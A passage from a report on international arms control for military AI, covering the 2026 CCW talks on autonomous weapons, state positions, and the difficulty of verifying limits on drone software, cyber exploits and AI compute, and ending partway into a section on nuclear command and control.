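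The CCW has made law under these rules, including a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and Protocol V in 2003. In December 2002 the parties told an expert group to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, meaning unexploded shells and abandoned ammunition, and they adopted it as Protocol V on 28 November 2003. In September, Norway cited the negotiating mandates of that period as a model for autonomous weapons. The comparison has limits, because Protocol V mainly requires states to clear up after a war and did not make anyone give up a weapon. The CCW has adopted no new protocol in the 23 years since, and the parties' attempts to restrict anti-vehicle mines in 2006 and cluster munitions in 2011 failed.

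### From informal talks to an agreed definition

After the 2014 informal meeting, the parties held two more, and in December 2016 their Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts. The group first met in November 2017. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, which the later drafts build on.

The next review conference, in December 2021, was the first at which a majority of the 125 parties wanted curbs on autonomous weapons (The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*). The United States preferred a code of conduct, and Russia thought existing law was enough (ABC News' *Nations renew talks on 'killer robots' as deal hopes narrow*). The conference could agree only to let the experts continue, without a concrete goal (Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021)). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal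 autonomous weapons systems* highlights the statement in the experts' short 2022 report that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including those involving such weapons.

The 2023 mandate gave the group ten meeting days a year for three years. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks closely, thought the mandate's cautious wording created only an illusion of movement towards negotiations. This criticism was fair about where the talks were heading but too pessimistic about their substance, since the group did agree on a definition of the weapons, which the American delegate said had "long eluded" it. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it took until the last night of its last session. At the March 2026 session, Belgium warned delegates against a "consensus spree" in which they deleted whatever anyone disliked (WILPF).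 Much of the text that later disappeared was removed in that way.

### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Its participants wanted very different timetables. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, and the Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States proposed taking five years to discuss non-binding guidelines (KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026)).

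Delegates could not discuss any of this on the first day because Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers, including the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups, spoke only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state backed the demand and that the session adjourned. Russia had explained its reasoning at another meeting in September, according to the UN transcript. It said that the rules of procedure do not give non-governmental organisations an automatic right to speak in plenary, and that some observers had used the floor to make political accusations against states.

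Russia had used this tactic before. In November 2024 the parties held their entire annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate (Reaching Critical Will). This year the dispute kept the parties from reviewing how states are carrying out the convention and its existing protocols, which is part of the conference's purpose. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that procedural disagreements were the cause and that she regretted the outcome all the more at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties (Anews).

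On the Thursday, Russia also asked for changes to the draft report, some of them to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported this while the talks were still under way. Its headline was premature, because the delegates emerged with a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", so the parties compromised by giving the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. (The Swiss broadcaster RTS, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, reported the word as "develop", probably because of translation.) The group will meet in March and August 2027. It will recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Accepting that recommendation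 will also require consensus among the parties. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to ban and which they can only regulate.

Nakamitsu called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are accurate. A mandate to elaborate an instrument goes further than one to formulate its elements, and it gives the group a text to work on. But neither the United States nor Russia has promised anything about the result, and either can still reject it in 2028.

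The talks probably keep ending in an extension because supporters of a treaty and Russia can both accept one, while neither can get its first choice. The expert group's mandate was due to expire, so a conference without any agreement would have closed the only forum on this subject in which the major military powers negotiate texts. Both sides wanted to avoid that. Russia regards talks in other forums as counterproductive, and a collapse in Geneva would have given other states a good reason to start them.

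### Who wants what

Russia considers existing law sufficient and told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. It argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm caused by war, and it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

The United States also thinks humanitarian law already provides the framework, so it prefers guidelines to a treaty. Diplomats told Reuters that its position had hardened during the six months before September and that it had formally approached at least six governments for support. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, lists Russia, India and Turkey among the states that share the American preference for guidelines. The American delegate nevertheless asked for more meetings each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions,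 and a voluntary exchange of information about how states apply the law to these weapons. This exchange would be a confidence-building measure that states could begin without settling the argument about a treaty.

The objections to a treaty are military as well as legal. ABC News reported in 2021 that some powers feared restraining themselves while their enemies, or armed groups, went ahead with autonomous weapons. India alluded to this concern in September when it said that states live in different security realities. It also asked for enough time to deliberate.

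China has avoided committing itself. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. In 2022 it had proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its description of them included that they cannot be stopped once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little.

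Britain called the CCW uniquely suited to the subject and asked for a mandate that could "command broad support", but it did not ask for negotiations. France could accept a negotiating mandate but would settle for less if others objected, and during the November conference it sought support for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. Germany's governing parties had promised in 2021 to work for a binding international ban, but in September 2026 the German delegate spoke only of "a meaningful instrument". News reports in November still counted Germany and France among the states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

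The states that want a protocol argue that more discussion will not settle the questions the experts left open. Austria said so in September, and warned that without clear shared law each government would apply its own interpretation. New Zealand and Norway thought negotiators could resolve the remaining disputes while drafting the instrument. Panama proposed limiting the meetings to five days if the parties merely renewed the old mandate. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument, but could accept a mix of legal and political commitments.

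The Red Cross wants a binding protocol that includes the two rules it proposed for the draft and also bans unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its delegate said in September that the experts had done what states asked of them and that their mandate was over. Part of the Red Cross's argument is moral and does not depend on how well the weapons work. Georgia Hinds, a Red Cross legal adviser, told NPR that letting an algorithm decide over life and death is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol and accused some states of abusing the consensus rule.

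Much of the disagreement over a treaty depends on whether existing law is clear enough. If it were, states would presumably agree on what it requires of a commander after she has launched a munition she cannot recall, and in September they did not. That weakens the Russian position, under which each state works out the answer for itself. It weakens the American position less, because guidelines could also spell out what the law requires. However, a government could ignore guidelines with fewer consequences than a treaty, and its successor would have no obligation to keep them.

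### What the head counts measure

Several counts of supporters circulated in November, and they measure different things. In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution with 163 states voting in favor, which the Red Cross described as a call to negotiate an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the conference. Its research arm, Automated Decision Research, had published two other totals in September in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

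| Count | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | October 2026 | Votes for a non-binding resolution in a committee of all UN members |
| 130 | September 2026 | States that had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument |
| 98 | November 2026 | States that the campaign counted as supporting a binding instrument halfway through the conference |
| 76 | September 2026 | States that had supported negotiations on the basis of the experts' text; 70 of them are CCW parties |

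The 163 votes are the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because a state can vote for "an instrument" and still want it to be voluntary. The total is also no higher than in December 2024, when, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), the Assembly passed a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, though that resolution asked for less and mainly arranged a meeting. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and the United States joined the opponents in 2025.

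The figure of 76 states is the most specific, and it matters most for the CCW because 70 of them are among the convention's 128 parties, which is more than half. But these states supported drafts under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before they had seen the final report. Delegates then cut several provisions from that report that many of the 76 wanted. Some countries are counted only because they belong to a group that made a joint statement.

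Few of these supporters take an active part in the Geneva talks. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the session in March, Automated Decision Research found that 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Supporters still outnumber opponents among the states that do the drafting, but by a much narrower margin. Under the consensus rule, a larger majority would not have changed the result.

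### Treaties without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty have several ways to get around a state's objection. Panama mentioned one in the CCW itself. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can require a conference on a new protocol. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so an objecting state could still block it.

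States can also negotiate outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited every willing government to return to Ottawa in a little over a year to sign a ban. The negotiators could decide by a two-thirds vote. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, the others refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. Norway opened a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded, after the CCW's 2006 review conference declined to negotiate on them. States adopted that ban in Dublin in May 2008.

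A third possibility is the General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports, was negotiated under a consensus rule, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week. Supporters of a draft from Geneva could do the same. The Assembly has already held one meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2025, which 96 countries attended.

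Potential supporters of such a treaty disagree mainly about whether it would be worth having without the states that build the weapons. In September, Singapore acknowledged that many would regard a binding instrument as the gold standard, but argued that it would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities did not join. Diplomats in Geneva had made the same argument in 2021 about a possible ban signed by dozens of countries that produced no autonomous weapons.

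The record on mines and cluster munitions supports both sides of the argument. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines and only about a dozen still do, although the United States, Russia, China and India never joined the ban. Commerce and reputation evidently influenced some states that the law did not bind. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, so a ban can weaken quickly when its members border a power that rejects it. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which has joined the ban on cluster munitions, have both used them in their war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine.

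Autonomous weapons differ from both in a way that favours a broad treaty. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that some are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. A country that makes none today may buy or assemble them in a few years, and a treaty could prevent that before its army depended on them. The treaty would have little effect on a war between major powers, where the most autonomous weapons are likely to be used.

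Weak rules that include the major powers can still be useful. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* found that less demanding agreements had preceded all six arms treaties it examined. The CCW's original protocol on mines had few members, many of which complied poorly, but it prepared the way for the ban on mines. Weak rules can also undermine stronger ones. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia, China and India, proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states rejected it, mostly because it would have given legal cover to weapons that the separate treaty on cluster munitions already banned for its members.

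A weak protocol should therefore be judged by whether it requires anything of the major powers that existing law does not. The September report mostly adds no such requirements, although the agreed definition will be useful to anyone who drafts a treaty later. If the group's work up to 2028 adds firm limits on time, area and targets, a text with American and Russian consent would be worth more than a stricter one without it. If it adds only more explanation of existing law, supporters would lose little by leaving the group and keeping the definition.

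States that want a treaty do not look ready to leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned in September against moving the talks to another forum, and South Korea and India gave similar warnings. Brazil called the CCW the best path but added that the aim "cannot be indefinitely postponed". This hesitation reduces the pressure on the states that object. In 1996 and 2006, by contrast, states began separate processes on landmines and cluster munitions within months of the CCW's failure to ban them.

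### Rules without a treaty

States have meanwhile written nonbinding rules for military AI in general, not only weapons. In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say senior officials should oversee the applications with the gravest consequences, armed forces should test systems throughout their working life, and someone should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. By the end of 2024 it had 58 endorsements, but none from Russia or China, and no one checks whether the endorsing governments comply.

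The declaration appeared during the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands co-hosted with South Korea in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported the summit's short call to action. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed blueprint, which China did not support. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. Kenya is to host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027, a month after the CCW group resumes. The REAIM summits have no consensus rule, so no country can veto a text, but the major powers have dropped out as the commitments have become more specific.

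The General Assembly has also taken up military AI. A 2024 resolution proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea affirmed that international law applies to AI at every stage of its military use, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A follow-up in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Assembly's talks are not confined to weapons, so they can cover the advisory systems that the CCW leaves aside, but they can produce only recommendations.

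The most detailed rules on autonomous weapons are national. In January 2023, the Pentagon updated its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires three senior officials to approve one before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement for an urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from the review, and the directive does not cover cyber tools.

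Some of the Pentagon directive's technical demands are stricter than anything in the September report. A weapon must function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. The Pentagon must test it again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. For the commander's radar munition, these rules would cover the thirty-minute limit and much of the question of later updates. American diplomats reportedly helped to remove the predictability requirement from the Geneva text, although their own military already demands something very similar of its weapons. This suggests that Washington objects less to the requirement itself than to an obligation to other states to meet it. The Pentagon has been revising the directive since June 2026. The secretary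 of defence has to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but does not have to consult another government.

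## Why software is hard to ban and to inspect

A government that promises to keep its weapons under human control may also have to prove to other states that it does. Neither the draft rules on autonomous weapons nor the UN's norms for cyberspace provide for inspectors. The nuclear and chemical treaties do, but their inspectors check things like weight and location, which software does not have.

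### What inspectors can weigh and seal

The IAEA works much like an auditor. A state without nuclear weapons declares its uranium and plutonium and reports what each plant holds, receives and ships. Inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them and measure their radiation to check the contents. They attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and install cameras that record between visits. Then they compare their measurements with the state's books and ask about any shortfall.

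The agency plans this work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of that much within one month. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities. They had drawn conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

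The audit depends on inspectors' access. Iran has kept them out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*. A year later the IAEA (2026) said that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of the material at those sites. In November it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or about ten significant quantities. The agency therefore still knows how much uranium to look for, and inspectors can find and weigh it if Iran lets them back in.

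The OPCW starts from declarations too. Parties must report their past activities with listed chemicals within 90 days of the end of the year, and planned activities before the next year begins (UK government, *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*). Inspectors visit some of the declared plants, recently about 200 a year, to compare equipment and records with the declaration and, where necessary, take samples. They also watch states destroy old weapons, and by 2023 had confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agents (Indian Chemical News, *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*).

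Undeclared chemicals are much harder to find. OPCW's *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) describes many gaps and inconsistencies that the agency's staff found in Syria's declaration over 11 years. They could visit undeclared sites and question former officials more freely only after the Assad government fell. But a state that hides a chemical arsenal still needs precursors, a plant and somewhere to store the product, and each can leave traces.

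A program or a trained model leaves far fewer traces than a physical weapon. Its owner can copy it in minutes, and even the largest models fit on a portable drive, so destroying one copy does not show that no others exist. The closest equivalent to the seals inspectors place on physical equipment is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can record the fingerprint of a drone's software and check a year later that the same file is still installed. A match does not rule out a second version stored elsewhere.

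Civilian use makes software even harder to control. A model that finds people in a camera image can guide a rescue team or a weapon, and police forces, carmakers and armies all have such models. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The United States refused, and the talks failed.

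### The price of openness

States could in principle solve these problems by letting inspectors see everything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that states seldom do this because inspections that reveal enough to show a state is complying may also reveal how to attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness can show compliance without making the state too vulnerable.

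They express the argument as a model of two states, one that may secretly arm and another that tries to find out. Without inspections, the arming state keeps its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the rival detects the cheating in a given period through its own spies and satellites, and λ is the chance that the cheating produces a working weapon in that period. G is what the cheat gains by getting the weapon rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the agreement can offer as a reward for honesty. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

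Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to cheat lowers a state's payoff by 1, succeeds one time in ten and adds 50 if it succeeds, and that the reward for honesty is 10. Ignoring the discount, the temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4, so a state that cheats must face at least a 40 per cent chance of losing the reward. The rival is bound to notice a finished weapon, but only 10 per cent of attempts produce one, so its spies must also catch unfinished work about one time in three. If they cannot, the state has to admit inspectors. But the inspectors may learn so much about its defences that their government would do better to break the agreement and attack.

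Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Although it no longer had the weapons that inspectors were looking for, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

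Software fits the model poorly, and the mismatch makes agreement look even harder. Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small because building weapons takes time. If a state can break its promise by changing a setting, λ is close to 1 and τ drops out of the inequality. Better detection no longer helps, since the violation is complete before anyone can respond. The model also assumes that everyone notices a finished weapon, which is true of a battleship but not of a changed setting.

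### A drone and an exploit

A drone can have one setting in which it sends its operator a picture and waits for approval, and another in which it strikes by itself. The camera, radio and warhead are the same in both, so neither a satellite photograph nor a walk around the hangar would show which setting is in use. An inspector would have to examine the software, and would then also learn which vehicles the drone recognises and which it misses. With a copy of the model, the inspector's government could prepare decoys that fool it. The drone's owner therefore has good military reasons to refuse inspection, even if it is keeping a promise not to use the autonomous setting.

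Even if the owner agreed, it could change the setting after the inspectors left. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* considers two remedies. A device on each drone could alert the other side to any change in the software, but a routine update on the eve of a war would then look like cheating. Engineers could instead put the permitted code in hardware that nobody can rewrite, but then the owner could not correct faults and could still replace the chip.

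Cyber weapons are even harder to show to inspectors. An exploit usually works only until the maker of the target software learns of the flaw. If a state showed its exploits to a rival's inspectors, the rival could repair the flaws on its own computers within a week, and might also use them against others. Inspection therefore comes close to destroying the weapon. A state could deliberately give up an exploit by reporting the flaw to the software's maker, and the published fix would be public evidence that it had done so. But however many flaws it reported, other states could not be sure it had kept no others secret.

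According to Daley (2026), who draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe in *Proving the Negative*, how hard a technology is to ban and inspect depends largely on how easily an outsider can distinguish its military from its civilian use, and how deeply it is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Missile silos are easy to recognise and do only one job. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Drone software and exploits are similarly hard to classify and deeply embedded. Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart from outside, but inspecting one reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, which helps explain why so many states accept IAEA inspections.

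### Five stages at which to set limits

Thomas Reinhold, a German computer scientist who works on arms control, proposes looking for controls at each stage of an AI system's life, from data and training to testing, deployment and use. A rule that fails at one stage may work at another. Reinhold and Reuter describe cyber tools and machine learning as "natural siblings" from a technical point of view, so the same list of stages can be used for both drones and cyber weapons.

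States could limit training data by forbidding armies to train target recognition on images of people or signals from civilian airports. To check this, inspectors would need the training files and digital fingerprints showing that nobody had swapped them. But armies collect much of this data through espionage and would not want to reveal what they have. States would have even less data to limit for models that find software flaws, because those models learn mostly from public code.

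The best limit on training is a cap on computing, because computing requires chips and electricity that outsiders can sometimes observe. A cap suits the largest general models, such as those that now break into simulated company networks. It hardly affects drones, because a few commercial chips are enough to train a program that recognises tanks.

Testing may offer more for drones. States could agree that a weapon must pass certain tests in front of foreign observers before they field it, such as breaking off an attack when a civilian vehicle enters the area. The observers would see what the drone does without reading its code. An honest state would still worry about revealing the drone's range and reaction time, and its army might later install different software. Fingerprints of the software taken at the test could help inspectors detect such a change if they had access to the fielded drones.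 This kind of testing would not work for exploits, because demonstrating one to observers would give it away.

States can limit the number, location and appearance of the weapons they deploy, and inspectors can count launchers and measure warheads. A cyber weapon has no launcher, so a limit would have to apply to the networks it enters. For example, states could promise not to place hidden access in each other's power grids. Defenders who found such access would have evidence of a violation, though not necessarily of who was responsible.

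Limits on use, such as a maximum search area or a ban on attacking hospitals, are the only limits both debates have discussed at length. Outsiders can check compliance mainly after an attack. The victim may have wreckage, video or server records that can show where and when the attack took place and what it hit, but these seldom show whether a person approved the strike. To find that out, investigators would need the attacker's own records, which the attacker could falsify unless the weapon stored them in a form that reveals tampering.

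### The conditions for success

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who wrote both the 2022 CNAS report and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list four conditions for feasible arms control: the rule must be clear, states must be able to follow it, they must be able to verify that others do, and the number of states that need to agree must be small.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Cyber weapons |
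|---|---|---|
| Desirability (military value against horror) | High value, since a drone that needs no radio link survives jamming; strong public unease about machines that kill people | High value, because they are cheap and deniable; horror mainly over attacks on hospitals and power |
| A clear rule | Only a working definition in the expert group's non-binding report, and no agreed limits on time, area or control | No agreed definition; clearer rules only about certain victims |
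| Ability to comply | A software fault could break a limit without an order | Code can spread beyond its target, and agents can enter systems by mistake |
| Ability to verify | The aircraft is visible, its setting is not | Little is visible before use, and showing an exploit spoils it |
| Few states needed | No, because many can buy or build drones | No, and criminals use the same tools |

Neither technology does well, but some rules are more workable than the table suggests. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually hold better in war than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. A rule should also be hard to break by accident. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. Similarly, one faulty software update could cause an autonomous weapon to attack a town, and retaliation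 could then end a ban on such attacks.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating what outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. The ban would be clear and fairly easy to check, but armies would find it much less desirable because they would have to give up a weapon they now use by the thousand in Ukraine. A rule on how unmanned ships behave near other ships would restrict militaries less, and crews could see for themselves whether a ship broke it.

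Verification is also not always necessary. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors and depends on what a laser's designers intended, yet it has worked so far, for a weapon that armies did not badly want. Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of retaliation does more to keep states to an agreement than the agreement's legal status. That fear works when an attack is visible and the attacker is known, so it restrains most drone strikes better than cyberattacks.

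### Counting chips instead of reading code

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international limits on the most powerful AI. The proposals address catastrophic risks from general models rather than particular weapons. Four of them would forbid training runs above a set threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

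Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, preventing misuse there, and finding chips that a state has hidden. They expect tracking to work because few companies control the supply. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. At monitored sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. As a last resort, they could have the power cut off.

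Inspection is weakest at finding hidden chips. A site with 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that around a million would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. The 10,000-chip detection threshold rests on a single open study. Intelligence services may be able to find smaller sites, and a state could deliberately conceal a larger one.

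Counting chips therefore works poorly for drones, whose models need little computing. It works better for the general models used in cyberattacks, but only during training, because running a finished model takes far less computing. Downloadable models also trail the best closed ones by only months. As training methods become more efficient, developers can reach the same ability with fewer chips, so states would have to keep lowering any chip threshold and look for ever smaller sites.

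### Logs and chips that record their own use

Engineers are trying to make computers produce evidence that their owners cannot alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers. The method does not require a processor that rival states both trust, which matters because each would suspect the other's chips of containing a hidden fault. Inspectors would still have to work out from the records whether the activity was allowed, and the method cannot reveal computers that a state has not declared.

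Most of this technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what governments can use now, including cloud providers' records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls. Meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and remote off-switches still need research. A treaty between rivals would most need these unfinished tools, because the ones available today rely largely on the cooperation of companies or governments.

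Daley imagines how such tools might support an agreement under which the United States and China announced large training runs in advance. Data centres would keep tamper-evident logs, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and request access if it found a discrepancy. The logs could still reveal secrets. The pattern of chip failures, for example, might show how reliable a country's computing is. Daley wants the records designed to show only whether a state is complying, and to let the inspected state check what information has left its territory. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody has shown it can work against a determined government.

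The same principle could apply to a drone. A sealed recorder might store only the time of launch, the search area and whether an operator approved the strike, not images. It would help most after a disputed attack, if the state agreed to hand it over. Such a recorder cannot help with an exploit, because the user can run the exploit from any computer.

### Export controls on hacking tools

Even if states cannot inspect cyber weapons, they can try to control who sells them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or run outside commands. The controls cover the systems that create, deliver and operate such programs, and the technology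 for developing them. Each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and members do not inspect one another.

The wording proved too broad. When the United States proposed rules to implement it in 2015, security companies objected that they would need licences for ordinary work, such as reporting a flaw to a colleague abroad or selling a tool that tests a customer's defences. The United States failed to renegotiate the text in 2016, but a year later the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to cyber incidents. The American rule took effect only in 2022.

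These controls can still hinder a company that sells spyware to governments, because it has an address, employees and customers. They do much less to control AI. They apply to tools "specially designed" for intrusion, while the models that built working exploits in Irregular's tests were general-purpose products that also write ordinary programs. The arrangement also generally exempts software that is freely available to the public, which would cover an open-weight model. In January 2025 the US government introduced export controls on the most powerful closed models but not on open ones. The next administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

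### AI as an inspector's assistant

Inspectors collect far more data than they can study, and AI can help sort it. The IAEA has been developing software that picks out unusual events in surveillance-camera footage, which inspectors otherwise review largely by eye. In June 2026 Japan's mission in Vienna told the agency's board that AI could make its safeguards more effective and efficient. The OPCW has run an AI research challenge, and in 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors. Analysts can also use AI to search satellite images for data centres, but when nothing visible shows what a building contains, AI has no more evidence than a person does.

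Better analysis may also make states less willing to be inspected. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that information collected to check an agreement can also bring a military advantage, so better monitoring does not always make agreement easier. Records that look harmless could become revealing when an AI system combines them with data on power use, job advertisements and satellite images. States would also have to consider what future systems might find in the data they hand over now.

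Daley describes a loop that could follow, in which a state that fears spying provides less data, the gaps leave doubts about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. The 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban partly followed this pattern. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

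Scientists from many countries later spent two decades testing methods that became part of the verification system for the 1996 comprehensive test ban treaty. Daley proposes similar joint trials for AI, in much shorter cycles. These trials would also have to measure the errors of the inspectors' AI. A state accused because a program flagged its data centre would ask how the program reached that result, and a full answer would show other states how to avoid detection.

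## Nuclear weapons: human decision and the security of command systems

No nuclear-armed state is likely to let a rival's inspectors study the computers that would warn its leaders of an attack. Limits on AI in these systems therefore depend on what governments promise and on how well they protect their own networks. Governments could draw on the autonomous weapons talks to promise that people will make decisions about using nuclear weapons, and on the cyber talks to declare some systems off limits to intruders.

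### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of its weapons. The American system is the best documented. A missile fired from Russia would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast would take perhaps half that. In that time the system has to detect the attack, assess it, advise the president, obtain a decision and transmit it.

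Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within about a minute of launch, and ground radars pick up the missile several minutes later. Computers have filtered these signals for decades. AI can also search for signs of an attack before any launch. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon was paying for programs that search satellite images and other data for mobile launchers preparing to fire. Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, said in October 2026 that AI was entering early warning and reconnaissance, and that it was hard to tell at what point people were really losing control (ETV Bharat, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, 2026).

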